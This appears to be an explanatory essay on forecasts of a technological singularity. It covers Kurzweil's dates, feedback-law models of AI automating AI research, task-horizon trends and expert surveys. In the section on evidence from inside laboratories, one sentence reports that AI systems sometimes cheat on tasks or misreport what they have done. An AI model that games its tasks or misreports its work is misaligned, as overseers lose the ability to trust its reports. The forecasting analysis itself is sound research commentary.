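The curve rises extremely fast, but its growth rate depends only on the date, not on x itself as in a hyperbola, so the formula gives a finite number for every year. The year 2045 is not a special point on the curve, and Kurzweil has said that his singularity is not literally infinite.

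Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from his threshold of a billion times all human intelligence. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, the same number as ten billion human brains perform, so a trillion dollars' worth of such machines would reach the threshold. For the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow from 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 to 10²⁶ in 2045, it must double 33 times in 22 years, or once every eight months. At that pace, a threshold of a million times all human intelligence would have given a date about seven years earlier.

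The date depends even more on the pace of doubling. With a doubling time of two years, the 33 doublings would take until 2089. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found that graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 took about two and a half years to double in performance per dollar. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil predicted another billionfold gain in 25 years, which would require a doubling every ten months. Computing has kept getting cheaper, as he predicted, but the performance per dollar of these chips has not accelerated as his date for the singularity requires.

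### How his predictions have scored

In 2010 Kurzweil graded the 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade predictions from the same book. They rated roughly half of those for 2009 as true or mostly true, and more than half of those for 2019 as plainly false. Part of the disagreement is probably because Kurzweil often predicted that a technology would be in common use, and a generous grader can give him credit if it merely exists.

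The later predictions about the brain for the years before 2029 have been inaccurate. A timeline in Computerwoche predicted that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025. Nobody has done this, and no microscopic robots are mapping brains from inside.

His economic predictions have been less accurate. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, found that from 2002 to 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s, although his theory implied that it should have risen.

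He attributed the gap to what the statistics leave out. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, and its full price counted towards national output. A smartphone hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds only a few hundred dollars, and free services hardly count at all. He estimated from the time Americans spend on Facebook that it was worth $287 billion to them in 2020.

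Some of this missing value is surely real, but the foundation points out that a government can't tax value that never passes through a transaction. It also suggests a simpler explanation, that each increase in computing power is worth less to people than the one before. Either way, if AI follows the same path, people could get much better software while the public money available for their food and rent barely grows. This is a more serious problem for the argument from general prosperity than a late date.

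### S-curves and complexity

Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Kurzweil had used, objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential forever. He argued that a quantity at the apparent "knee" of an S-curve can grow only about another hundredfold. More cautiously, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observed in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010) that every other technology so far had followed an S-curve. A new technology sometimes takes over when the old one levels off, but progress sometimes meets a hard limit.

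Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he describes the overall exponential as a series of many S-curves. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moravec described how experienced engineers in the mid-1970s, when the smallest parts of a chip measured about 3 micrometres, explained in detail why progress was about to end. Laboratories already had most of the solutions, and companies paid to develop these when they needed them.

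Engineers have replaced the main technology in computing hardware four times, which is decent evidence that they will do it again but doesn't show when. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to slow down by about 2020 and thought carbon nanotubes were their most likely successor. Chipmakers still use silicon and have kept increasing computing power through more parallel and more specialised designs. Crewed spaceflight shows that a successor may also never arrive. Someone projecting its progress forward from the 1969 moon landing would have expected large lunar bases long ago.

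Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted for the sake of argument that hardware would keep improving, but saw no law by which software or knowledge of the brain would do the same. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and called this the "complexity brake". The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that data about the brain might be growing exponentially while insight grew only linearly.

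Moravec had already given part of the reply in 1998, when he argued that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one. The brain's basic design must therefore be fairly regular, with learning filling in the detail. AI has since developed in much this way. Programmers write a comparatively short training program, and the system learns most of its abilities from data. Allen and Greaves were probably right that neuroscience would not produce a model of the mind on Kurzweil's schedule, but AI researchers made rapid progress without one.

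A more recent attempt to fit S-curves to AI itself comes from Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*. They counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the running total with a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of AI research:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp[−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ]).

Here aᵢ is the number of systems that wave i eventually adds, mᵢ is the year it grows fastest, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. The present wave, based on deep learning, grows fastest in 2024 and fades around 2035 to 2040. A separate count of AI papers gave nearly the same dates. Jin and colleagues concluded that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another wave.

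This is weak evidence against a singularity. The model is based on counts of systems and papers, not on what the systems can do, so a single system that could do most human work would add only one to the total. The data also stop in 2023, just before the estimated midpoint, so the curve's ceiling is largely a guess. A rival formula of the type Johansen and Sornette used, which leads to a singularity date, fitted the total almost as well, explaining 99.95% of the variation compared with 99.96% for this model.

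### The 2029 date as seen from late 2026

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 seemed far-fetched to most people when he published *The Singularity Is Near*, but it is now on the early side of ordinary opinion. In January 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation reported that some of its scholars believed AGI had already arrived, on a loose definition, in systems such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, though a fully reliable substitute for a remote worker was still some way off. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus put "strong AGI" at 2033. In July 2026 its forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032.

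Kurzweil's prediction could easily fail in its broad version even if the narrow one succeeds. The narrow version is that an AI will pass a Turing test, and judges in short text conversations already often mistake the best chatbots for people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him making the broad version, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which would include plumbing and nursing. AI systems in late 2026 are better than most people at difficult mathematics and much programming, but far worse at handling objects in an unfamiliar kitchen.

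If the 2029 forecast came true, it would not confirm the argument from cheap hardware, because AI companies train their leading systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars, not on $1,000 computers. Moravec thought nobody would use such expensive machines to do what one person can do. In the same paper, he also foresaw that a large computer could do the training once and owners could then copy the result to any number of cheaper machines. Copying spreads the cost over millions of users, which is why companies didn't wait for computing power equal to a brain's to cost $1,000.

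Even if human-level AI arrived in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, that would be little evidence that the singularity will follow in 2045. He based the sixteen-year gap on the falling price of computing. The gap could be far shorter if human-level systems took over AI research, or longer if research then ran short of chips or time for experiments.

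## Dates taken from models of AI that improves AI

The time between human-level AI and a singularity depends on how much AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into technical progress, and several groups have applied it to AI software. The equation gives that time, counted from the day AI does all of the research. To get a calendar date, forecasters must also estimate when that day will come, often from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

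### The feedback law

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a working paper whose many authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much a given stock of chips can do with it, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much progress rises with labour, so at λ = 1 doubling the labour doubles the progress. The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Chan and colleagues leave hardware out because better software can be used in research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to build.

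Once AI does all the research, labour depends on the software itself. If software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, then E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+e), with c = k^λ and e = λ − β,

which is Good's intelligence explosion as an equation. Dividing by A^(1+e) and integrating from a starting value A₀ gives

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − e·c·A₀^e·t)^(1/e).

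If e is above 0, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at the date

T = 1 / (e·c·A₀^e).

There is no such date if e is 0 or below. Growth is exponential when e is 0, and when e is below 0, A keeps rising but at an ever smaller percentage rate. The returns ratio r = λ/β gives the same test, since r is above 1 exactly when e is above 0.

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so e = 0.39 and r is about 1.39. They assume that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Li and colleagues put these values into the formula. A doubling time of 4.5 months is a growth rate of (ln 2)/4.5 = 0.154 a month. That rate equals c·A₀^e, so T = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months. The table gives the same calculation for weaker feedback and for a slower start, with β held at 1.01.

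| e | r | T if software now doubles every 4.5 months | T if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 16.65 months | 33 months |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 32 months | 65 months |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 65 months | 130 months |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 54 years | 108 years |
| 0 or less | 1 or less | never | never |

Lowering r from 1.39 to 1.10 adds four years, and the error in existing estimates of r is larger than that reduction. Li and colleagues call their numbers illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts of AI development.

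Chan and colleagues also regard the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Their headline figure is that progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. This comes later than the 16.65 months at which Li and colleagues reach infinity because Chan and colleagues let the first doubling take a full 4.5 months. In the continuous formula, growth is already accelerating during that time, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months. If the first doubling is fixed at 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity after 19 months.

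AI does not yet do all AI research, so adding 16.65 months to October 2026, which gives early 2028, does not produce a forecast. The calculation also assumes that progress at the moment of full automation is no faster than now. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI system produces about 500,000 tokens on research work that would take a person a working day, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. That increase would shorten the wait if so many researchers could work usefully at the same time, as the formula assumes.

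### Random ideas, fixed delays and an uncertain exponent

In the formula, progress is continuous. Li and colleagues instead modeled it as separate ideas that arrive at random, and more often as the software improves. In their model, randomness affects only when the explosion happens, not whether it does. The result is a range of dates instead of a single date, and the range is wider if progress consists of a few large ideas than if it consists of many small ones.

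| Effect of each idea on software quality | Average wait | Range containing 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

These ranges assume that e is known exactly. Uncertainty about e matters much more, because T is proportional to 1/e, so halving e doubles the wait. If e can take any value near zero, very long waits are common enough to make the average wait infinite, even counting only cases where the explosion is certain to come, though the median remains finite. For illustration, Li and colleagues chose a distribution for r that matches the error range of one published estimate. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases the median wait is 17 months, but 15% of the waits exceed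 five years and 7% exceed ten.

Forecasters put much lower odds on a large acceleration soon. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. These odds are consistent with the higher ones because the forecasters also had to allow for the chance that AI would not take over the research in time.

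Developers must train, test and install an improvement before it adds anything to the research workforce. When Li and colleagues included a fixed delay in the feedback, A no longer reached infinity at any date, however short the delay and whatever the value of r. But with a three-month delay and the same exponents, the number of times A had doubled would still eventually double about every six months.

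The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derived a more general rule. He treats self-improvement as a series of rounds, as when a microphone picks up its own amplified sound and each pass through the speaker makes it louder. A finite-time singularity requires two things:

- The rounds must get shorter fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.
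- The gains from the rounds must add up to more than any fixed limit.

Suppose computers double in speed after two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. But if every round of research must take at least a week, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short.

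He also found that ordinary continuous equations can produce this intermediate kind of growth, which is faster than any exponential but has no final date. The rule dA/dt = A·log A produces the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred. If each round has a minimum length, such growth becomes the normal outcome instead of a special case. It could easily be fast enough to satisfy Good's definition or too fast for people to follow. But the formula would no longer supply a date, so the forecaster would have to choose a threshold, as Kurzweil did.

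### Estimating the returns ratio

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. The value of r is 1 if doubling the research input doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples the efficiency. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language modelling, Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research input, with estimates of software progress.

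The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1, at which the loop would slow down over time.

Counting papers is a crude measure of research effort. Language models depend on residual connections, a design feature that came largely from work on computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill also had little more than an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady. If the recent "reasoning" models sped up progress, the calculation doesn't reflect it.

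They therefore tried a second method, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Computing takes about two thirds of research spending, so in logarithms, combined input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew by 1.1, which puts r at about 0.96, now just below the threshold. Tripling each year means doubling every 7.6 months. Replacing the earlier doubling time of 4.5 months with this one, and keeping e at 0.39, moves the blow-up from 16.65 months to 28.

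All these estimates come from years when companies were buying chips very quickly. Some software improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings big gains in large training runs and small ones otherwise. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from the added chips, and r would be lower if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, cut his median estimate to about 3, partly to allow for the growth in computing power. He then lowered it again because researchers with a fixed stock of chips would no longer have the easy discoveries that each increase in scale had made possible.

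Other errors push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and they treat a better system as if it were only more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues point out that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one exceptional researcher. If so, a gain in ability is worth more than the formula implies. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have achieved little.

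Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it at the much faster growth these forecasts involve. It predicts that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The available estimates make it quite plausible that r is above 1, but they do not support a date accurate to within a year or even a decade.

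### Computing power and experiments

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. To show how much this could matter, Ho and Whitfill assume that experiments account for two thirds of the research input, as the share of spending on them suggests, and that the supply of chips stays fixed while the number of automated researchers grows. Under a standard formula in which more labour can partly make up for scarce chips, only the remaining third of the input grows with the software. This reduces the effective value of r to a third of the original estimate, which brings all of their central estimates below 1.

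A less forgiving formula limits the acceleration outright. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines one that combines computing power K and labour L, which with equal weights is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Let K and L both equal 1 today. If ρ is −0.2, the labour term shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and F can never exceed (½)^(−5) = 32. An unlimited supply of perfect researchers would therefore make software progress at most about 30 times faster. A year of progress at today's rate would take about twelve days. But research effort would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow again and A would never reach infinity.

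The data do not settle whether ρ is negative. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on labour and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour can substitute for computing power fairly easily. In a second model, which allows for the growing size of the leading AI systems, the result is reversed. The choice between the models depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the systems they are meant to improve. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, though researchers already predict some results for large systems from very small ones.

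*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a Forethought report by Eth and Davidson, replies that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the obstacle could shrink as the software improves. This reply works well against the objection that training takes too long (leading runs can last three months or more), and companies can also keep improving one model after its initial training instead of starting again. It works less well against the shortage of chips, because if better algorithms also let companies train larger systems, and experiments have to match the size of those systems, each experiment uses as much of the available computing power as before.

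The feedback loop could also include chips and money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that feed one another, with higher output paying for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. Tasks that AI could not yet do did not prevent it if automation advanced quickly enough. That condition is hard to check because nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate.

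### Walsh's objections

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made several of these points in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), before the recent models existed. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but gave six reasons to doubt that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow.

One of the strongest arguments, in his view, is that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to learn tasks. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but it was people, not speech recognisers, who slowly improved deep learning. This was a fair description of AI in 2016 but is now largely out of date, because language models write programs, including those that train language models. In tests that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems working alone found better solutions than human experts to one problem in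 AI safety research. It remains uncertain whether such systems can invent a fundamentally better way of learning, rather than make many small improvements to the present one.

His point about diminishing returns has held up better. If each generation of a system gains half as much as the one before, it can go on improving forever without doubling its original intelligence. This case fails Ord's requirement that the gains exceed every fixed limit, and it corresponds to values of r below 1 in the feedback law. Walsh had no measurements of how quickly returns diminish in AI research, so his example shows that self-improvement can level off, but not how likely this is.

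He also argued that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This counts against forecasts based only on hardware. It also counts somewhat against the feedback law, because E = kA assumes that more copies of a system are as good as better researchers.

Two more of Walsh's reasons are that physical laws constrain any machine and that some problems are too hard to solve in general, even with exponentially growing computing power. Neither reason helps much in forecasting dates, because the limits could lie far above human ability, and Walsh accepted that AI often finds workable answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches such limits.

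His remaining reason is that human intelligence may have no special importance as a starting point for a runaway. Forecasters who count from the moment AI matches people have to answer this objection. The feedback law avoids it because it starts from the moment AI can do all the research, which could come before or after AI matches people at everything else.

### From task lengths to a starting date

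To estimate when AI could do the research, many forecasters use measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A system's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR measured a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. It measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a month later. The horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three.

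Chan and colleagues extend the faster trend and tentatively estimate that AI systems would be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. The next table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and shows when it would reach three longer tasks. The table assumes 2,000 working hours in a year and includes a doubling time of a little over four months, which is close to several later estimates.

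| Task length | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4¼ months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Ten working years | Late 2028 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

The choice of doubling time matters about as much as the choice of task. No measurement can establish how long a task an AI system must handle to replace a research team, so choosing the row is a matter of judgement.

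The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its model of AI that improves AI in April 2025, alongside the scenario *AI 2027*. One of its methods worked roughly as follows.

1. Choose the task length at which an AI system could replace the best programmers at an AI company, which the group called a "superhuman coder".
2. Extend METR's trend to that length, with some chance that the doublings get faster.
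3. Estimate how long people alone would need to get from there to each later stage, such as full automation of AI research.
4. Divide each of those times by the speed-up that AI would by then be giving to research.

For example, a stage that would take people eight years would take about four months if AI made research 25 times faster.

Much of the result comes from step 2. In the faster version of the original forecast, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whether the starting task lasts a minute or a week. A forecaster who uses this version has therefore assumed a finite-time singularity in task length before considering any feedback from AI research.

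*AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and by late 2025 he gave a date of around 2030. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, so the inputs were still changing a year after the scenario's release.

METR can no longer check the trend well because its test set has too few tasks longer than 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable. The last reliable reading is a lower bound from spring 2026. A horizon measured at 50% success also overstates what a system can do unsupervised. A project with ten steps, each with an even chance of failing beyond repair, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

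### Evidence from inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to report how much of their research is done by AI. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that the company accepted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. By mid-August, coding agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked.

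These figures show that the companies are automating their work very quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how much faster the research is going. All come from companies that gain from appearing ahead, and Anthropic used its own models to rate its work. As Li and colleagues point out, running time measures neither effective research labour nor r. OpenAI acknowledged that more computing power had contributed to its gains and that people still had to steer the work.

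Automating a large share of a project may speed it up only a little. Suppose AI instantly does the work that used to take 26% of people's time on a project, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then gets only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times faster. At 90% it would be ten times faster and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the acceleration would come from automating the last and hardest tasks. Those tasks have not yet been automated. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done.

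Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* interprets the same advances sceptically. It argues that AI's success rate will rise from between 1% and 5% to 95% on tasks across many kinds of work, but that AI will not become intelligent enough in any one field to transform it. The software industry would keep largely the same constraints. This account fits the uneven abilities of present systems, but it does not rule out an explosion, because the feedback law requires reliable performance across all the ordinary tasks of AI research.

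*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, is the most direct test of the loop. It asks whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stopped growing. According to Chan and colleagues, the gains from automation are not yet large enough for that, though newer systems are probably getting close. A better estimate would require figures that the companies do not publish in full, showing how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

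## Dates from expert surveys and forecasters, and how past dates fared

Anyone modelling AI that improves AI needs a starting date, and many people take theirs from expert opinion. Survey organisers ask experts when AI will match or surpass people at most or all work, but almost never when a singularity will happen, so getting a singularity date from the answers requires an assumption about what happens after AI reaches that level.

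### From human-level AI to a singularity

A few researchers have also asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 170 people, many of them AI researchers, in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence, defined as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Asked how long machines would then take to go far beyond human ability, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of two years or less and a 75% chance of thirty years or less. So even someone sure that human-level AI will arrive in 2045 could place superintelligence anywhere from the late 2040s to after 2075.

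AI Impacts asked about something closer to Good's intelligence explosion in a survey it ran in 2016 and published in 2017. The respondents had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

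| Answer | Probability range | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half the respondents put the chance at 40% or lower, and fewer than a third put it above 60%. In the next round, the median answer was "about even chance", according to *2022 AI expert survey results*. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of human-level AI.

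The question contains no date, so someone who thought that AI would do no research before 2200 could still call the argument quite likely. Whether the argument is right also depends largely on how fast returns to research diminish, and knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone an expert on that. The answers still give a reason not to treat a survey's date for human-level AI as a date for a singularity, since doing so assumes a rapid explosion that only a minority of these researchers thought likely.

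### Recent dates for human-level AI

The fourth AI Impacts survey was published in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio describes the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The even-chance date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

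With a response rate of 10%, readers may suspect that only people excited or worried about AI took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives some evidence against this, mostly from the 2023 round, in which 15% responded. The organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so correcting for that would make the forecast date slightly earlier. The FAQ still calls the forecasts rough estimates.

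A bigger gap in the sample is researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in these places. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff see new systems before the public does, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, so their confidence is only partly evidence that such progress is coming.

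A panel of experts and superforecasters gave later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They answered in April and May 2026, and the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
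- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists forecast whether, and when, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. This at least provides a way to settle the forecast, which Vinge and Kurzweil did not offer. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. A footnote in the same post describes AGI differently, as AI that beats the best human performance on most non-physical tasks, so not everyone may have had the same event in mind.

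Both years leave out the one in five chance that the panel never agrees this century. For an even chance overall, the probability given arrival before 2100 has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' forecasts reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so 62.5% falls about halfway between, in 2057. The calculation is rough because it treats the medians of many people as one person's forecast, but it shows that including the chance of no arrival this century makes the date several years later.

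The institute also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Farming began one of Hanson's growth modes, so many experts seem to take a change on that scale seriously. Their answers don't imply that the economy would double every few weeks, or that anyone expects it to.

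Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from volunteers, has much earlier dates. In July 2026 about 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general" AI at August 2028, and about 1,900 put the first general AI system at October 2032. The weaker milestone requires one system to pass a set of tests that includes a text conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one adds harder tests and the assembly of a model car. In 2020 Metaculus forecasters thought general AI was about fifty years away. The forecast has changed little since January 2026, when it was 2033, perhaps partly because better language models do not by themselves produce a robot that can build the car.

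*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports the newest and smallest poll, in which the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median at about 2029. Cybernews also asked about AI that improves itself with little human help; 26.2% said it already existed and 21.4% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% thought AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough, and the timing of a breakthrough is hard to forecast to within a couple of years.

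| Forecasters | Answers from | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
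| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | General AI, including a test with a robot | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI at the level of a well-trained person in many intellectual tasks | About 2029 |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes physical work, which should make its milestone easier to reach than the one in the AI Impacts survey, but its experts gave a later date. Who answers and how the question is asked can affect the forecast date as much as which event the survey asks about.

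### Every task and every job

AI Impacts asked about almost the same ability in two ways and found that the wording had a very large effect on the forecasts. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the latest survey, the date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation of labor.

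The table adds the earlier rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 2022 and 2023 dates for occupations.

| Year of answers | Machines do every task | Machines could do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

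An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *AI impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a commentary on the 2023 results, says the contrast between the two dates makes no sense and considers the date for tasks more carefully reasoned.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. Respondents may well have read the question that way, but the definition covers only what machines could do. Another likely cause is that respondents who were asked about jobs had to begin by naming an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particularly difficult job would naturally lead them to give a later date, whereas "every task" may suggest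 ordinary tasks. According to Portfolio, the organisers do not know why the gap is so large.

The two dates are 56 years apart, so the survey doesn't show whether lower wages would be a problem for people now at work or for their grandchildren. Neither date is a forecast of when wages would collapse. A collapse could begin long before machines can do every job, or some time after if companies are slow to use them.

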